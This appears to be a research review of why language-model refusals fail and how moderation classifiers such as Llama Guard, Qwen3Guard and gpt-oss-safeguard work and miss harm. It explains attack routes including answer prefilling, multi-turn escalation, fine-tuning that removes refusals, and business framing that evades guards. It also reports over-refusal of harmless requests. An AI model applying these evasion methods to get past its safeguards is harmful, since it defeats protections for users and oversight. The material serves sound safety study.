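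Training a model on more kinds of input can block some attacks, but it has limits. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful role-play prompt, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and other attack methods still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter can't flag a message that only the main model can read.

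Training against known forms of attack has continued to help, as GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts suggests. Developers also test more widely. Anthropic, for example, tests harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. But its broader behavioural audit, in which one model probes another in thousands of simulated scenarios, is mostly in English, and Anthropic warns that this underweights misbehaviour that is more common in other languages. Combined attacks also remain a concern. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety data.

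### Shallow safety training

These two hypotheses concern the kinds of prompt that defeat a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked instead at the model's answers and found, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as the start of its answer, the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect by changing only the opening words.

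To see whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers collected harmful answers and compared how the two versions of the model predicted each successive token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position k is

D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × log[π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k)].

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. π_aligned and π_base are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models give to that token. If the two models give the same probabilities, the divergence D_k is zero. Suppose only two openings are possible, and the safety-trained model gives the refusal a probability of 0.98 while the base model gives it 0.10. D_k is then about 2.2. In the real models, D_k was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards,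 so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train refusals. People who write demonstrations don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model earns its reward on answers that it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has no chance to penalise what would follow. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product,

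π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁),

where h₁ is its first token and h_>1 is the rest. If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is still 1. An attacker who gets past the first token then meets no resistance.

Some programming interfaces allow this through a feature called prefill, in which the user supplies the beginning of the answer and the model continues it. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. Other attacks exploit the same weakness indirectly, by searching for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing or by sampling answers until one doesn't begin with a refusal.

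As a repair, the researchers trained the model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary requests and the model's own original answers, to preserve its usefulness. Training minimised

loss = α E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where r is the refusal, h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and its answer. The researchers set α to 0.2. In half of the safety examples k was zero, which gives a normal refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The attack success rates on the same 330 requests changed as follows:

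| How the attack avoids a refusing opening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searching for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling repeatedly with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the prompts found by search still worked almost a fifth of the time.

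Later training methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes safety training in stages and measures how much it lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0 with staged training, up from 3.3 with the baseline method. Assuming natural logarithms, staged training made a typical token about 8,000 times less likely, compared with 27 times for the baseline. The model trained in stages was also less likely to continue an unsafe answer when its opening was supplied.

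*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested much longer openings, supplying models with up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer. Models with deepened safety training resisted only the shorter openings, and the refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell to between about 0% and 15%. When the researchers repeated the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, placing it after the harmful text, Sonnet 4 refused at least 90% of the time at every length. In models whose activations they could read, a linear probe at such markers kept refusals near 100%. The models could evidently still recognise the harm after thousands of tokens, but they didn't act on that recognition in the middle of an answer.

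Anthropic has dealt with the problem partly by withdrawing the feature. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, outside users have generally been unable to supply an unfinished answer since Claude Opus 4.6. This protects the hosted product whether or not the model has become more resistant. Anthropic still tests a weaker variant, in which the attacker inserts complete harmful turns into the conversation as though the model had written them. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, was about as susceptible to this as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Some of the Mythos 5.1 tests also inserted text into the model's reasoning, which commercial users cannot do.

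### Reasoning before the answer

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason first, so that it can judge a request before it commits to any opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) examines a related design, in which the model writes an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, and then a reply. The effect of safety training spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Reasoning first therefore made the reply depend on the decision instead of the opening words, although training also made the reply itself somewhat more resistant.

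Results from commercial models don't show whether reasoning helps a model refuse, because the models differ in too many other ways. Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, and without a system prompt it responded harmlessly to 96.94% of single harmful requests, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a refusal. Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.71% in the same evaluation, averaged over runs with and without reasoning.

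A summary of a model's reasoning can also expose material that the answer leaves out. Anthropic found some cases, including a few about child safety, in which the summary of Mythos 5's reasoning contained sensitive text that the final answer correctly withheld. It advised developers to limit access to these summaries where children or people with bad intentions might see them.

### Long conversations

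A user can get a model to help with a harmful goal through a series of requests that each look acceptable. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes these failures to both causes described in *Jailbroken*. Models learn to follow instructions across turns, and their safety data contained few conversations like this.

The decline can be quick. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine fell below 4.0 by the third turn, possibly because their extra training had weakened their safeguards. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used longer conversations and kept the harmful goal and general procedure fixed. Models from different developers deteriorated in similar ways, and a strong start did not guarantee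 safety later. The researchers attribute this to the user's persistence and not to the number of turns alone.

Some of the problem may have little to do with safety. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites research in which performance on ordinary tasks fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived over several turns. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) covers a closer parallel, medical questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. Larger models were better at keeping a correct answer when a user repeatedly suggested wrong ones. They were much worse at continuing to abstain. Refusing a harmful request also means continuing to withhold an answer, so the same weakness may affect refusals, although the study did not test them.

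Anthropic's figures show that Fable 5, without a system prompt, did much worse in conversations than on single requests. On child safety, it handled 100% of single harmful requests appropriately but only 88% of conversations. On suicide and self-harm, the figures were 99.34% and 58%, the second with a margin of error of 14 points. With the claude.ai system prompt, the figure for suicide and self-harm conversations rose to 96%.

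The two figures in each pair are not directly comparable. In the longer tests, another model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation towards harm, and Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well throughout. A model that handled each turn correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get through ten turns without a mistake only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). So some of the gap could arise even if the model were no weaker on the tenth turn than on the first. The Japanese medical scores are better evidence of a real decline, because each turn has its own score.

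One remedy is for the model to judge the conversation as a whole. Anthropic's reviewers considered this the clearest strength of Mythos 5. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model refused the later requests because it considered them together with the earlier ones. In tests on violent extremism, it also rejected attempts to "start fresh" partway through the conversation.

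The improvement did not fully carry over to the next model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In conversations, it performed similarly to Mythos 5 overall but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic also acknowledges that its behavioural audit has limited coverage of very long interactions.

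### Fine-tuning after safety training

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own examples, for instance to make it answer in a company's preferred style. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the customer means no harm and the data is harmless.

Qi and colleagues linked the problem to shallow training. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most in the first few tokens of an answer. After six updates to the weights, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries raised it to 23.4%. But the same summaries barely changed the rate for Google's Gemma, and mathematics problems raised Llama's rate only to 3.3%.

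The researchers then tried to protect the opening of the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning makes each token in the customer's examples more probable. Their version multiplies the size of the adjustment at position t by a weight,

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log π_aligned(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)]).

π_aligned is the probability that the original safety-trained model gives to the example's token y_t, and π_θ is the probability under the model in training. Both take the request and the preceding tokens into account. The constant β_t sets the strength of the protection. At the start the two models agree and the weight is 1. If training has made a token ten times as probable, the weight falls to 0.02 when β_t is 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.89 when β_t is 0.1, the value for all tokens after the fifth. The opening soon stops changing while the rest of the answer goes on learning.

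With this method, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the conversation summaries raised it to 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the quality of the summaries barely declined. On mathematics, the method reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, they fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on five harmless data sets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3%.

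Data sets of general instructions and answers weakened refusals the most. Alpaca, a popular data set of this kind, weakened them in all 21 versions of the seven main models that were trained on it with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the mathematics problems weakened them in OLMo-2-13B. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same collection of mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially, even in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiment. A customer therefore cannot safely assume that fine-tuning on a narrow, technical data set will leave refusals intact.

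A weaker refusal could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does but refuses less. Cao and colleagues separated these possibilities with linear probes. They trained the probes on each original model to tell the two kinds of request apart and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation as

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation.

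At the last token of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests (d′) stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original value in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the end of the marker that starts the assistant's turn, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, against 87% in the others. The scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

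This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models forget what is harmful. It doesn't prove that they use the information the probe detects, and the experiment covered only open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, it suggests that a repair should preserve the link between recognising harm and refusing. *RefusalGuard* presents one such method, which protects the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning. The method kept the models much safer than ordinary fine-tuning did and left their mathematics scores competitive.

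Commercial fine-tuning interfaces screen the training data, but *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) showed that deliberate attacks through them could still remove refusals from closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Screening for harmful examples also does little to stop harmless data from accidentally weakening refusals.

OpenAI is now closing this route through restrictions on self-serve fine-tuning, which it announced in May 2026. A customer quoted the company's email in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, and guessed that the aim was to save money. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

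## How a moderation classifier judges a message

A moderation classifier can block an answer that a chat model should have refused to give. Meta's Llama Guard is a convenient one to examine because Meta published its weights, its instructions and an account of its training data. Inan and colleagues built it from Llama 2, and it outputs its verdict as text.

### From text to score

Llama Guard takes as input a single block of text in four parts. The first is the policy, a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one forbids. The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning, which covers crimes that fit none of the others, such as theft. Some descriptions are strict. If a user expresses an intent to self-harm, even a supportive answer breaks the policy if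 it doesn't link to health resources.

The second part is an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's answers. The third is the conversation, and the fourth sets the format of the verdict. Changing a few words of the instruction changes which side is judged, so one model can serve as both an input classifier and an exchange classifier.

The verdict starts with "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. Like any language model, Llama Guard computes a probability for every token that could come next, and each of these two words is a single token in its vocabulary. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" therefore serves as the score:

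score = e^(z_unsafe) / Σ_v e^(z_v).

Here z_v is the raw number that the network computes for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model card for the July 2024 version, includes a harmless example in which a user has forgotten how to kill a process (stop a running program) in Linux and the assistant explains the command. Suppose the classifier computes 3.0 for "safe", 1.4 for "unsafe" (both invented values) and very low numbers for everything else. Since e^1.4 is about 4.06 and e^3.0 about 20.09, the score is 4.06/24.15, or 0.17. The provider's software would let the answer through at a threshold of 0.5 but block it at 0.1, even though the written verdict would be "safe".

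A provider that uses only the written verdict is in effect applying a threshold of about 0.5. If it uses the score instead, it can be stricter or more lenient without retraining the model. It can also get a score for a single category by listing only that category in the policy.

### Training the model to follow the list

Inan and colleagues took only the opening prompts from conversations in Anthropic's harmlessness data. A version of Llama wrote new answers, some complying and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and recorded the category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of which went into training. About half of the prompts were safe. The categories were uneven, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and only 89 for suicide and self-harm.

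A model trained on these labels alone could memorise the six categories and ignore the list in its input. To discourage this, the researchers varied the list between examples. Sometimes they removed a random selection of the categories that the message did not violate and kept the label. Sometimes they removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". A request for help making illegal drugs is then unsafe if the list includes controlled substances and safe if it omits them. Because the message is the same, the model can get both right only by using the list. The researchers also shuffled the numbering so the model could not rely on a category's usual number.

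This trains the model to ignore categories that a provider has removed, but not to apply ones that a provider has added, because every example draws on the same six. The researchers had to test the model on data labelled under someone else's policy to find out how well it handles an unfamiliar one.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are disallowed, and recall is the share of disallowed messages that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises how well the classifier ranks disallowed messages above harmless ones.

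For example, a classifier might score five messages 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, where the first, second and fourth are disallowed. A threshold just below 0.9 flags only the first message, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. Lowering the threshold to just below 0.8 keeps precision at 1 and raises recall to 2/3. A threshold just below 0.4 catches the last disallowed message but also flags the harmless one at 0.6, so precision falls to 3/4. Averaging the precision at these three thresholds gives an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.92. A perfect ranking would give 1, and a random one would give roughly the share of disallowed messages in the data, which is about 0.48 for the prompts in Meta's own set.

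The researchers compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. Those two return a score for each category, so the researchers used the highest one as the overall score. They tested all three on Meta's own data, on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its categories, and on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 samples from real conversations with a chatbot. The areas were as follows:

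| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own set, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own set, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Much of Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's set comes from the policy used to label it. Neither of the other tools had a category for illegal weapons or drugs. On prompts about weapons, OpenAI's service scored 0.035, barely better than the roughly 0.02 expected from a random ranking, but that score doesn't measure how well it detects the content OpenAI built it to detect. The other two sets are fairer comparisons. Llama Guard came within 0.01 of OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own data, without having trained on any of it, and it led on ToxicChat, which was new to all three tools.

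Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's dataset rose slightly, from 0.837 to 0.847, when the researchers replaced the six categories in its prompt with OpenAI's. When they also added two to four examples of each category, it scored 0.872, higher than OpenAI's service.

The area under the curve may not show how a tool behaves at the threshold a provider uses. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's service caught only 25% of the disallowed prompts in Meta's set, though 87% of the prompts it flagged were disallowed. Llama Guard caught 86%, and 88% of the prompts it flagged were disallowed. GPT-4, which had written instructions but no special training, caught 95%, but only 72% of the prompts it flagged were disallowed.

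### OpenAI's fixed-category classifier

OpenAI built its moderation endpoint for real customer traffic, where disallowed content is rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. Annotators labelling a random sample would therefore spend most of their time on harmless text.

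The classifier is a small GPT model with its last layer replaced by eight small networks, each of which outputs the probability of one category. Five of the categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are severe forms: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The classifier receives the message without the policy, which is encoded only in the labels on the training examples, so OpenAI has to relabel data and retrain the model to change the policy it applies.

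To find rare examples, the researchers used active learning, which uses the current model's scores to help select messages for people to label. The model scores a large sample of traffic, and the researchers pick some messages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classification is least certain. People label these messages, then the researchers retrain the model and repeat the process. In one experiment, they ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 messages and labelling about 2,000. Random selection found self-harm at a rate of 0.09%, or about two examples in 2,000, while active learning found it at 1.85%, or about 37. Active learning also found 22 times as many hateful threats as random selection.

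Finding more examples did not stop the model from learning shortcuts. An early version confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. The researchers added synthetic sentences that apply the same negative description to a group of people and to an object, such as a black blanket, to teach the model that neither the description nor the mention of a group is enough to make a sentence hateful. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the area under the curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551 on production traffic.

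Markov and colleagues had already found the pattern that appears in Meta's results, in which classifiers tended to do better on their own developer's data. Their classifier beat Perspective on data labelled under OpenAI's categories, but Perspective did better on four of the five labels in data from Jigsaw, the unit that makes Perspective.

### Longer lists and graded verdicts

Meta kept Llama Guard's design and added to its list of categories. Llama Guard 3, with eight billion parameters, has 14 categories. Thirteen come from a standard list of hazards by the industry consortium MLCommons: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content and elections. Meta added abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a model run programs. According to Meta's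 *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, has the same categories and can also process images.

A ready-made list of categories does not suit every business. The default "specialised advice" category forbids specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so explaining a user's blood test could violate it. A health service would want to delete or rewrite that category. Other categories depend on facts that a classifier cannot get from the conversation, such as whether a claim about a living person is false. Meta recommends more complex systems where defamation, intellectual property or elections matter a great deal.

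Meta also tried to reduce false positives by training Llama Guard 3 on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On Meta's internal English test, the false positive rate fell from 8.1% for Llama Guard 2 to 4.0% for Llama Guard 3, and the F1 score rose from 0.877 to 0.939. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), at a single threshold. However, Llama Guard 3 still flagged 17.6% of harmless answers that involved tools.

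WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard that Han and colleagues released in 2024, also detects whether an answer is a refusal, so it is useful for measuring over-refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares it with other guards. WildGuard's F1 averaged 85.8 across seven English prompt sets, against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. On a multilingual set of toxic prompts, WildGuard scored 93.9 in English but averaged only 43.9 across all the languages.

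Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. It adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. To create this label, the Qwen Team split the training data in two. It trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on each half by changing the proportion of safe examples, then ran both on the other half. It labeled examples controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. A provider can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

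Which mode scores better depends on who labeled the test set. The eight-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test set, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation set. The model's reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each set. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, close to WildGuard's 85.8 and slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. A provider benefits from having two modes only if it can find out which one fits its policy.

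### Judging an unfinished answer

Chat models show their answers as they write them, so a guard that waits for the end may act after the user has read the harmful part. A guard that rereads the answer from the beginning every 32 tokens can act sooner, but it processes 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token answer. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reads each token once. It has two small classification layers on top of a language model, one that judges the prompt and one that labels each token of the answer as it arrives.

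Training this version requires knowing where an answer becomes harmful, and people often disagree about the exact token. The Qwen Team estimated it automatically by cutting each harmful answer off after every token in turn and having several language models write continuations. A token became a candidate if the ordinary Qwen3Guard labelled at least 85% of its continuations unsafe or controversial. Because models might continue a harmless opening harmfully, a second model also had to label the text up to that token unsafe. The team took the first token that passed both tests as the start of the harm.

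A streaming guard judges the text at every token, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless tokens, independently of one another, it would flag 39% of harmless 500-token answers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Qwen3Guard therefore acts only when two tokens in a row look harmful. If errors were independent, this would reduce the 39% to about 0.05%, but errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the benefit is smaller.

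The eight-billion-parameter streaming version averaged 81.1 on English answers, and the version that reads the whole answer averaged 83.9. In 86% of 813 test answers, the streaming version's first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators marked as the start of the harm. Reasoning text was harder, and when the test included the chat model's chain of thought, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Token labels may not be essential, since *NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a streaming guard that needs none.

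### A policy supplied at run time

Llama Guard accepts a new policy in its prompt, but its training covered only one short list of harm categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, built to apply any policy a developer writes. A gaming forum, for example, could use one to find posts about cheating. The model receives the policy and the content, reasons in a chain of thought, and gives a verdict. The developer can read the reasoning, revise an ambiguous rule, and try again without collecting new labels.

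The models are open versions of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing. OpenAI limits this with the same kind of two-stage check that it uses on GPT-6 Astra, and sets the first-stage classifiers to miss as little as possible. If the reasoner needs 100 times as much computing per message as a first-stage classifier, and runs only on the 5% of messages that the classifier flags, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 6 units per message, instead of 100.

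OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models applied several policies at once and got credit for an input only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it came from, 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The specialised training helped, but even the best system got at least one policy wrong on almost half of the inputs. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. This makes gpt-oss-safeguard most useful where those labels do not exist or the policy changes often.

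Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on English and Chinese prompts, many of them disguised by attack techniques, and on the reasoning and final answers that four models produced in response. Three large models supplied the correct labels by majority vote. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (7B) | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
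| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |

About 57% of the prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score about 73, the same as Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than its smaller predecessor both here and in the Qwen Team's tests, though neither comparison measures its ability to read images. Qwen3Guard, which gives a verdict without reasoning, beat gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts and final answers but not on reasoning text. These guards differ in size, training data and policy, so the scores cannot show whether reasoning made a difference.

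### Whether a guard needs to reason

Several research groups have trained guards to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, assuming that this makes them more accurate. The best-known example is GuardReasoner, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Na (2026) objected in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that earlier work had not isolated the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning guards also differed in base model, size and data from the guards they were compared with.

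Na's experiment used GuardReasoner's training set of 127,465 examples, each with labels and a written explanation. Na trained some copies of a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters to write the explanation and then the labels, and others to write only the labels, keeping everything else the same. The F1 score, averaged over three runs, was 81.35 with explanations and 81.42 without. In T5, a smaller model of a different type, writing explanations lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, though Na attributes this drop partly to how such models generate text and treats the result as secondary evidence.

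Na then trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder (a model that reads the whole input at once) that generates no text. Its three small output layers classify whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. LeanGuard averaged 82.90, against 82.05 for the released one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and 82.50 for the three-billion-parameter version. It needs about a hundredth of the computation because a reasoning guard has to generate around a hundred tokens, one after another, before it classifies the message.

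The explanations seem to justify decisions the guard has already made. When Na regenerated the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. A linear probe on the guard's activations gave the harmful label a confidence of about 0.67 both early in the explanation and at the verdict.

Reasoning also made the score less useful for setting a threshold. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. After writing an explanation, the reasoning guard gives most messages a score close to 0 or 1, so the scores barely separate clear cases from doubtful ones. Chegini and colleagues, whom Na cites, reported a related trade-off in 2025, but in their tests reasoning did improve overall accuracy.

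Na's evidence is strong for small guards with a fixed policy and weaker beyond that. The controlled comparison covers only the 1.24-billion-parameter Llama and T5. At three billion parameters, Na compared GuardReasoner with LeanGuard, but the two differ in much more than reasoning. Na also argues that reasoning does not make guards more robust to mistakes in the training labels. LeanGuard scored 80.56 with 30% of its labels corrupted, but Na did not train a reasoning guard on corrupted labels for comparison.

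Na acknowledges that the standard tests may also be too easy for reasoning to improve results, since they require a short judgement under a policy that the model has learned in training. Na expects reasoning to help more with rules that combine several conditions or require several steps, and OpenAI makes a similar case for gpt-oss-safeguard. LeanGuard does not take a policy as input, so a provider with new rules would have to label new data and retrain it. The two positions are compatible, since a provider could use a small classifier for stable rules and heavy traffic, and a reasoning model for new or complicated rules.

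*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) extends the argument to guards that read images as well as text, and reports that a guard trained only on labels matches a reasoning guard at judging finished answers. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise called CoLaGuard, a guard that learns from written explanations but gradually replaces them with a fixed number of internal steps. This lets it do some computation before the verdict without having to write it out.

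CoLaGuard omits the explanation for its verdict. An explanation can be useful even if it never changes the verdict, because a reviewer can check it. Na suggests generating one afterwards, only when somebody asks. However, guards are not yet good at supporting their verdicts. Wu and colleagues also asked each guard to quote the words that justified its decision, and measured how much the quotes overlapped with reference passages. The best guard's overlap was below 15% for prompts, reasoning and final answers, although its verdicts had F1 scores of 84 to 88.

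## What moderation classifiers miss

A guard model can score well on average on a public test and still miss most requests of certain kinds. It may miss a request because the wording is unlike its training data, the text is in a form it cannot process, the harm depends on information missing from its input, or the harm falls outside the categories in its policy. The remedy depends on the cause. More training data can help with unfamiliar wording, for example, but cannot supply missing information.

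### Unfamiliar wording

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. The guards had one to nine billion parameters and included models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, including real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 and 500 harmless prompts. Young wrote the other 145, all but ten of them harmful. About half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research (47) or corporate business (28). The rest included social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), multi-step requests and cases at the edge of a typical policy.

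Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts, but for some of them the drop in accuracy overstates the decline in detection. Harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set and only 7% of the new one, so the accuracy of a guard that allowed everything would have fallen from 38% to 7% without its detection getting worse. The last two columns below correct for this by giving the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. These shares are calculated from Young's totals, assuming each guard allowed all ten harmless new prompts. If a guard blocked some of them, its figure for new prompts would be up to seven points higher.

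| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 43% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard, the best guard on public prompts, missed most of the harmful prompts in the new set. Llama Guard 3 caught few harmful prompts in either set, and its accuracy fell 26 points almost entirely because the mix of harmful and harmless prompts changed. Business framing was the most effective way to get harmful prompts past the guards. Across all ten guards, the error rate on the 28 prompts that used it was 96.8%, and the most successful guard caught only a quarter of them.

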